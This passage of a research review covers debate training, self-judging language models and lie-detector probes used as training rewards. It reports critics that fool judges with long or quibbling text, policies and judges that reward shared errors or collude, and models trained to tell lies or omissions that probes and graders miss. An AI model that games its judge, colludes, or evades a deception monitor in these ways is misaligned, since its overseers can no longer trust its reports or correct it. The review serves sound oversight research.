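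The two results are compatible. Choosing the best of ten gives a KL divergence of only about 1.4 by the formula Gao and colleagues used for overoptimisation, and it can't produce tricks the model never tries. A policy in training has thousands of steps to learn what a frozen critic misses. In RLAC, the frozen critic's accusations were no better than chance within a few rounds, but RLAC still checked each claim against Wikipedia. Debate has no such check, so once the critic stops finding errors, only the judge can catch them. A long training run with a frozen copy of the same model playing Bob would test this explanation.

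### A check for cycling

The win rate can stay steady while both sides keep changing in step, so Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Against the same opponent, Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling.

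These matches paired versions from points up to 5% of the training run apart. They could miss a slow cycle, in which a late Alice became vulnerable to a trick that Bob had dropped much earlier. Matching the final Alice against Bobs from every stage of training would be a better check.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob can also fool the judge. In the early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, although at 150 Bob began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. A short limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake.

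Even with the limit, Bob didn't become honest. In most runs his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and at first he often did. Late in training he rarely did, since he got no reward when the judge accepted a solution. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate there too, but critics learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why the team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

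Easy problems could well encourage bad critiques. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of the time, and any further reward must come from misleading the judge. But Kenton and colleagues also saw critics dominate in their early runs, so harder problems don't prevent this. The word limit is the better-supported explanation, because adding it changed the outcome within one project. Rewarding the critic only for rejections and letting it speak last can't explain the difference, since the successful debates did both. Neither project varied the difficulty and the word limit separately.

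Solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse, because the effect on training depends on the kind of error the judge makes. When Alice fools the judge, it accepts wrong solutions, and training makes them more common. When Bob fools the judge, it rejects correct ones. Suppose it accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Many training methods compare attempts at the same problem, so correct attempts still earn more reward on average. Alice stops learning only if Bob persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, much as a GAN's generator stops learning when the discriminator is too good.

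The judge also limits how much a critic can help. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key, and Bob learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When Bob's reward depended on convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict, Bob improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

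### When a critique helps an AI judge

Earlier studies gave the judge a different handicap. The judge had to answer a question about a short story that only the debaters could read. Julian Michael explains in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debaters could show the judge certified quotations, which gave the judge some evidence that neither side could fake. Researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

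Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on this task in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the first study to report that such training made the judge more accurate. Training consultants to be more persuasive had no such effect. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the study showed that the judge got better at choosing between two answers, not that the models gave better answers of their own.

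Judges who can see all the evidence benefit less consistently from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a consultant defending its own solution without a critic. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones.

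| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
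| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(The percentages cover verdicts that were correct. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.)

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critique. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge often summarised the critique instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can't establish a general rule. Their June 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of judge capability.

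Where debate worked, it cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false-negative rate about the same. False positives do the most harm in training because they reward wrong answers. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further replies changed almost nothing. But none of these models trained on the verdicts, so the critics could not learn how to exploit the judge.

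### Human judges and false beliefs

A judge can work through the steps of a mathematical argument, but factual questions are harder to settle by reasoning, and people often come to them with a mistaken belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general subject.

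People choosing between two statements were right 41.3% of the time before a debate (38 of 92 people) and 57.6% afterwards (53 of 92). With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points either way, so these judges may still have done no better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

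Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Among judges given no instruction about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude's decline could be due to chance. The stronger AI judges also knew most of the answers already, so they had less to gain than the people did. To imitate prejudice, Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, but a model following such an instruction may not behave like a person who actually holds the belief.

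They also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models, although with three judges the reversal wasn't statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing debate on contested facts. It used 121 claims about COVID-19, for example about how well cloth masks work, that experts had checked against scientific articles. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim and cited sources, or a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

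| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. The single adviser hurt people with mainstream views. With the adviser, 22.9% of their judgements went from right to wrong, compared with 8.6% after a debate. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

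Whether people judge more accurately after a debate than with a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is right. Based on the published breakdown, people judged correctly about 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Accuracy after a debate was 70.1%, which a single adviser would have exceeded if it were right more than about 70% of the time. Ordinary chatbots are right more often than that on many subjects, so debate is most useful on subjects where they are less reliable, or where training has taught them to persuade.

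AI judges did well here, unlike most of those in the study by Carro and colleagues. After GPT-4o debates, default AI judges were 69.8% accurate, and judges instructed to imitate people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate. Rahman and colleagues didn't train the debaters on any of these verdicts, so the debaters couldn't learn which false arguments their judges tended to believe.

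## Models that judge themselves: collusion and evaluator collapse

Kenton and colleagues kept their judge separate from the debaters and never trained it. In *self-rewarding* training, the same model writes several answers to a question, scores them without access to the correct answer, and then learns to prefer its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones. The method needs only a list of questions. Because the judge and the policy are the same model, the judge never falls behind the policy, but it also has the same blind spots.

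Developers can use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, or they can use the current weights for both the policy and the judge. In the second case, every change to the policy also changes the judge, even though the judge gets no new labels.

### Coordination and shared errors

A policy and a judge can reward each other for falsehoods without the agreement that the word "collusion" suggests. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It gives this answer as the policy and accepts it as the judge, so training makes the answer more likely. Deliberate coordination would require more, such as the policy adding a phrase because the judge treats it as a signal to approve.

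Judges from other developers can help distinguish collusion from shared errors. A private signal between a model and its judge should not fool them, but an error that most models find plausible should. The evidence on self-judging points mainly to shared errors.

Separate agents that check each other's work can also collude. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) measured how often two agents both accepted each other's work without the evidence their rules required. This happened in 65.0% of episodes before training against collusion and 1.0% afterwards.

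### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Zhou tested self-rewarding training on school mathematics problems, mainly with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, judged them, and trained on its own judgements by preference optimisation. The held-out audit checked the model's answers to 1,319 other problems against the answer key.

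Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy reached 73.5 points.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy this low by having the policy return only an answer and a short trace, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the same model solved 84% of a related set of problems.

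Training updated a small set of added weights, but the paper doesn't specify whether the model used them when judging, so the judge may have changed between rounds. A frozen judge could also explain the result. The frozen judge described earlier, which came to accept 89% of wrong answers, was this model's starting version, and Zhou tested it on a subset of 128 problems. Accuracy on this subset was 29.9% after training. If the frozen judge accepted about 96% of correct answers, as it did on the full test, it would have accepted about 91% of all answers, which matches the rate Zhou reports.

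The wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They were shorter after training than before, so the policy didn't achieve this by padding its answers.

Two controls showed no inflation. In one, Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval but changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than one point, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from preference optimisation itself. The other control used TruthfulQA, where the judge ended up accepting slightly fewer answers than were true, a gap of −4.1 points. However, the model already answered 89% of these questions truthfully, which left few false answers for training to make more convincing.

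Inflation also doesn't occur in every run. When Zhou used Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose from about 65% to 81–86% in three of five runs, but not in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five.

### A panel with the same weakness

Zhou then showed the Qwen3-4B policy's answers to judges that had played no part in its training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each accepted, in the run with the smallest effect:

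| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy can't have coordinated with Gemma or Llama, so most of what it learned must work on language models generally. Llama's smaller rise suggests that some of it was specific to the Qwen family. After training, the panel of three accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers across three runs.

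A panel helps most when its members make unrelated mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of neatly written wrong answers and 10% of clumsy ones, and half of the wrong answers are neat. Each judge then accepts 50% of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5%. Because they share a preference for neat writing, all three accept 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or about 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer neat, all three accept 72.9%.

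Zhou proved a general version of this. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, the most plausible errors will get past any voting rule in which an extra vote can only help an answer. The proof assumes that all judges respond to the same kind of plausibility, which is only partly true in practice. After training, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes were independent.

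The panel was no safer as a source of reward. When Zhou trained the policy on the panel's approval, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which had no role in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### How large the gap can get

The judge–truth gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects no correct one. It then equals the share of answers that are wrong, so

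gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it follows from the definitions and holds for any judge. Only a version that uses accuracy from before training could fail, and only if training made the policy less accurate. The experiments are more informative about how closely training approaches the limit:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
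|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The gap was small because the policy made few mistakes.

Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on problems that the policy usually gets wrong, and there are such problems even when its reasoning is not artificially limited. In another test, Zhou had the smaller Qwen3-1.7B write programs with full reasoning and judge them itself. Choosing the program it rated highest out of 16, instead of a random one, raised the gap from 20 to 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

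### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to work out each mathematics problem for itself and to reject the policy's answer when unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. In the next version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, and the policy's answer passed only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

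The drop follows from the matching rule. If the policy's answer is wrong and the judge's answer matches it, the judge's answer is wrong too. A wrong answer can therefore pass only when the judge makes a mistake:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on problems the policy got wrong

The *independence bound* is the highest rate at which a judge should accept wrong answers if the policy's answer doesn't influence it. Such a judge should be as accurate as when it works alone. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems alone, so the bound is about 7%. The actual rate was lower because the judge also had to make the same mistake as the policy. The judge that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers was far above the bound, so it can't have followed its instructions to solve the problems independently and then compare answers.

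Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of the steps, but the amount of reasoning probably changed as well, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Qwen3-4B solved about a fifth of the problems as the policy, without reasoning. It was right 97% of the time as a judge that answered first, so it must have had room to reason. In the Gemma runs, the judge that scored answers could write up to 256 tokens, while the one that solved the problems itself could write up to 2,048.

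The idea also prevented the inflation when used as a training reward. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. However, the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

Having the judge answer first fails when it can't solve the problem. On the programming tasks, this increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge but reduced it from 38 to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The strict version also requires short answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for biographies and essays.

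It also does not protect against shared false beliefs. A model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital will give that answer and then accept it when judging. The bound still holds, but the judge's accuracy on such questions is zero, so the limit is 100%.

### Judges that collapse

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own rewards agreement. Some methods do this openly by sampling many answers to a question and treating the most common one as correct. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of training on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. At first, about 95% of the rewards were correct, because even a wrong majority answer leads to deserved penalties for other wrong answers. As the model's answers became more alike, the share of correct rewards fell to about 80%, while the share of correct majority answers stayed near 70%.

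Voting can't expose a wrong answer once nearly every attempt gives it, a problem Pan and colleagues call the *consensus trap*. To avoid this, they also trained the same model as a verifier, teaching it to accept the majority answer and reject the rarest one. These labels are often wrong, but in mathematics the majority answer is right more often than the rarest. A question stayed in training only if the verifier approved its majority answer.

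The share of majority answers that were correct among the remaining questions rose from 75% to 88%. The table shows average accuracy on four tests, on the first attempt and after the model had checked and possibly revised its answer. (The averages for the frozen verifier follow from its four published scores.)

| | First attempt | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.4% | 27.1% |
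| Majority vote alone | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| Verifier without training | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| Co-trained verifier | 36.9% | 38.7% |

Without its own training, the verifier added almost nothing to the majority vote, so updating it helped even without an answer key. But the trained verifier still accepted about half of the wrong majority answers. If most of the model's answers repeat a popular misconception, such as a superstition, and only one is true, the verifier could also learn to accept the misconception and reject the true answer.

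Co-training can also ruin the verifier. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method for training verifiers, the verifier learned to reject every answer, and accuracy after checking fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They suggest that wrong answers were more varied than right ones and dominated what the verifier learned. Their own method avoided the collapse by training on equal numbers of answers to accept and to reject, with a different algorithm.

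Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, found the opposite failure. They trained Command R7B, a model from the company Cohere, to follow instructions such as word limits. The model checked its own answers against a list of requirements, and the same weights served as policy and judge. Training can then raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. The judge drifted towards saying yes to everything, a failure that Dash and colleagues call *always-yes collapse*. IFEval, a test that a program can grade exactly, revealed the damage:

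| Source of reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9% |
| Same weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Same weights, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate frozen model, 20 billion parameters | 200 | 82.4% |
| Exact checking program | 200 | 87.2% |

The frozen copy neither helped nor hurt. The safeguards included several votes on each requirement, a penalty for yes votes on answers that had failed, and further training of the judge on its own confident verdicts. Every safeguarded version described in the paper also used examples with known correct labels, so it is unclear whether the other safeguards would have prevented collapse without an outside source of correct labels. A stronger frozen judge helped more than any of the safeguards, although the runs differed in length.

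### Labels from the way an answer was produced

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge model on labels that don't come from the judge's own scores. A challenger model writes tasks that a solver model should find difficult, the solver answers them, and the judge scores the answers. The judge then trains on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it.

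In half the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other half, the challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, scores rose through all ten rounds of training, while two competing methods peaked after the second. One rewarded majority answers. The other, from *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used no judge and trained a model to prefer answers it wrote with a hint.

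Chu and colleagues also ran their system with the judge frozen:

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Updated judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen version improved as much as the full system for three rounds and then levelled off. It achieved 82% of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Since it levelled off without collapsing, the experiment suggests that updating raises the limit on improvement, but not that it prevents reward hacking. The full system's advantage was larger on open-ended tasks, but it is less certain there because other language models graded those tasks and may share the judge's weaknesses. With Llama-3.2-3B as the policy, the full system gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

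"Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the tasks. The judge started as an existing reward model trained on preference data, so the system had an outside source of judgement from the beginning.

### Do the orderings track truth?

Chu and colleagues checked their pairs with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic. In the first round, Opus preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 87.9% of the time, but it preferred the combined answer to the single attempt only 21.1% of the time. Training used equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so only about 54% of the labels matched Opus's preferences, little better than chance. The combined answer won more than half of its comparisons from the fourth round onwards, and its win rate later reached about 70% to 80%. By then the solver's win rate against the challenger had fallen to about 66%.

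The solver-over-challenger labels are also not fully independent of the judge, because the solver is trained to earn high scores from it. If the solver learns a trick that the judge scores highly, the preferred answers in these pairs will contain that trick, and training the judge on them may make it score the trick even higher.

There is no sign that this happened on a large scale. On an independent test of reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.9%, with the largest gain on pairs in which the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Accuracy also rose on mathematics problems with answer keys. The keys were not used for rewards, but Chu and colleagues used the benchmark averages to decide which version of each system to report, so the benchmarks were not a fully independent check.

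None of this tests facts that the models don't know. Splitting a mathematics problem into steps can prevent mistakes, but a model that doesn't know a date still won't know it after splitting a biography into childhood, career and death. The combined biography may contain more invented details, and the judge would then learn to prefer it.

### How far a model's own signals can take it

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared training on a model's own verdicts with training on true labels. They used puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Gemma 3 4B initially solved 31.0% of them. The model then judged each of its answers several times and trained only on those with clear verdicts, which raised accuracy to 40.7%. A second round using its own verdicts raised accuracy to at most 43.3%, whereas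 one using true labels raised it to 53.2%.

Four versions of self-training, including repeated revision and a progression from easy to hard puzzles, ended with scores between 40.7% and 44.8%. Results depended heavily on the starting model. A model with 1 billion parameters improved from 7.8% to 8.4%, while one with 12 billion reached 52.8%, close to its 53.6% with true labels. Training a model on its own verdicts can help it use abilities it already has, provided that it can judge answers well enough.

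In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), Li, Shan and colleagues found that a model's verdicts on its own answers could improve on majority voting by more than 5 percentage points when the answers disagreed, but not at all when nearly all of them agreed. Their method therefore uses the verifier to choose among answers only when agreement is low. It trains the verifier on questions with high agreement, where the majority is usually right. But a widespread misconception would also produce high agreement, so the verifier would learn to accept it as true.

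Training can also fail when a system writes its own questions. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), one model writes short programs and another predicts their output. The paper reports that removing the check on which tasks enter training caused irreversible collapse, regardless of the reward used. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier systems, which improved quickly and then became unstable as the questions grew trivial or impossible.

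### Peer prediction

A judge's opinion may not be necessary at all. *Peer prediction* is a fixed scoring rule from economics that rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely participant B's answer is, first alone and then after reading participant A's answer. A's score is

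log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, A scores log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, A scores −0.69. A's total score is the sum over all the other participants and experts. The intuition is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so an informed answer helps predict uninformed ones.

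Under this rule, honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts hold the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related. Qiu and colleagues proved an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, provided there are many participants, they come from the same population as the experts, and their disagreements are limited. Neither result covers deception by a group acting together, only by a single participant acting alone.

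The theorem is also about honesty (whether a model reports what it believes) rather than truthfulness (whether what it reports is true). If every model believes that a broken mirror brings bad luck, an answer stating this false belief predicts the others' answers very well.

To test the rule in training, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction, using an expert with 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers. The same training had little effect on an undamaged model. They collected the pairs in advance, so the policy could not search over many rounds for answers that exploit the expert.

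Weak experts often worked better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can predict B's answer without help, while a weak one has to rely on A's. In one comparison, the expert's scores had a correlation with correctness of 0.19 when it had 500 million parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. They recommend choosing the expert using a small set of questions with known answers, so the method may still need some labels.

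The rule can fail against groups of deceivers. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two or more were deceptive. The rule worked better with a much smaller expert, but the results became inconsistent when three of the four participants were deceptive.

The correlation between average score and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with less accurate answers. The rule therefore worked worst on the kind of factual question found in TruthfulQA. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics.

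## Lie detectors and honesty graders as training targets

Models that judge their own answers in words often accept wrong ones as correct. Their activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text, may be more informative. Researchers have trained simple classifiers on these numbers to recognise lies, and some now use these classifiers to train models. A model trained this way may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the classifier misses.

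### How a probe reads a model

The usual lie detector is a *linear probe*. If h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, the probe computes

z = w · h + b

and converts z into a probability that the answer is deceptive. Developers run answers with known labels through the model and choose the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive answers score high and truthful ones low. They then set a threshold above which the detector flags an answer. A lower threshold raises the detection rate (the share of lies flagged, also called the true-positive rate), but it also causes more false alarms on truthful answers.

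The probe finds only a direction in which the labelled examples differ, and they may differ in style or wording as well as honesty. Researchers take a high score to mean that the model internally represents its own statement as deceptive, but the score may also reflect these other differences. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that their detector relied partly on syntax.

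A detector that is accurate before training may not stay accurate when a policy is trained against it. Suppose truthful answers score −2, deceptive ones score +2, and the threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the answers score −5 and −1, and the detector flags nothing. The two groups are still 4 points apart, so a new threshold of −3 would separate them. A policy can also keep its activations for each answer the same and switch to lies that the detector already missed.

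### Labels that reward undetected lies

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, the prompt for an entertainment app's AI includes the fact that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks the AI whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the prompt, so every label has a clear basis.

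They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data and used it once, to help label the rest. A simulated cheap labeller prefers a lie unless the detector flags it, in which case an expert steps in. Undetected lies get 2 points, truthful answers 1 and detected lies −1. The chance that the labels favour the lie in a pair is

e^(lie's points) / (e^(lie's points) + e^(truth's points))

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper prints 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%.)

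Llama models were then trained using the labels, with one of two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the existing pairs. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the policy write several answers to each question and compares their scores from a reward model trained on the labels. The table shows results for three of these policies, tested on 100 prompts, with GPT-4o judging which answers were deceptive. The third column is calculated from the formula.

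| Algorithm | Lies detected during labelling | Pairs in which labels favoured the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the second row, the labels favoured the truth in most pairs, yet the policy lied almost every time. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, so the same method can make a model much more or much less honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that GRPO policies lied in over 85% of answers when the detector caught 60–70% of lies, and in under 25% when it caught more than 80%. DPO policies never lied in more than 65% of answers.

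### When an undetected lie pays

If the detector flags a lie with probability p, the lie's expected reward is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A truthful answer earns 1, so lying pays only if p is below one third. By this calculation, a detector that catches 57% of lies should be more than good enough. But p isn't the same for every lie. Suppose the data contain two kinds:

| | Share of lies in the data | Detected | Expected reward |
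|---|---|---|---|
| Easily detected lies | 75% | 90% | −0.7 |
| Rarely detected lies | 25% | 10% | 1.7 |
| All lies | 100% | 70% | −0.1 |

The average lie gets much less reward than the truth, but a lie that is rarely detected gets 0.7 more than the truth. A model trained with GRPO can find these rarely detected lies because it generates its own answers and learns from their scores. DPO instead uses one fixed pair of answers per question and doesn't score the model's own attempts. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model trained this way mostly learns how often the labels favour lies, not which lies escape detection.

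Raising the detection rate means that fewer kinds of lie still earn a reward, and that the reward model has fewer training examples from which to learn to reward them.

The KL penalty also matters, because it subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. In this example, lying is worthwhile only if that amount is less than 0.7. If switching to rarely detected lies took a divergence of 10, a β of 0.1 would subtract 1 point and keep the policy honest, but a β of 0.05 would subtract only 0.5, and lying would still be worthwhile. In the experiments, with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut deception from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught about 91%, β mattered much less. The penalty discourages lying only when the model it keeps the policy close to is mostly honest.

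### Larger models and subtler lies

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters, holding the KL divergence near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. They trained the largest model only once. Part of this trend predated training, since the smallest models already lied in about 80% of answers and the largest in under 20%. They found that the final rate depended about as much on how deceptive the model was before reinforcement learning as on the reward model's preference for undetected lies.

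Penalizing flagged answers without expert review worked about as well, even when a detector trained on other data wrongly flagged roughly half of the truthful answers.

Cundy and Gleave's deception rates are probably too low, because training moved the policy towards omissions and euphemisms that their judge, GPT-4o, tended to miss. They graded the same answers with GPT-4o's original instructions and with stricter ones that also count misleading omissions. For the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, the deception rate was 23.5% with the original instructions and 30.0% with the stricter ones. For a policy trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies, the rates were 57.5% and 74.0%. A person reviewed the 33 disagreements about the trained policy and agreed with the stricter grading in 28.

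The detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of lie. It almost perfectly separated truthful answers from lies that the researchers had instructed the model to tell. But it flagged only 9% of the lies that the 8-billion-parameter model told without instruction, and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that these uninstructed lies were subtle, and that some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Still, they are closer than the instructed lies to what a lie detector would have to catch in practice.

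### Refitting the probe as the model changes

Neither of these projects updated the detector while the policy trained. Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted theirs only after training, and the measured rates of undetected deception hardly changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen and updated probes, mainly for harmful answers. Training calculates weight changes that move the model's activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary, so the policy can exploit the probe directly, as the flow model of Han and colleagues could exploit its critic. A KL penalty limits how much the model's outputs change on ordinary requests.

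With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together across the boundary, as in the example with scores of −2 and +2. When the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model, harmfulness fell substantially. Fitting the probe from scratch each time worked about as well.

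However, the model rarely learned to refuse. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled. The probe penalises unwanted behaviour but doesn't specify a good answer.

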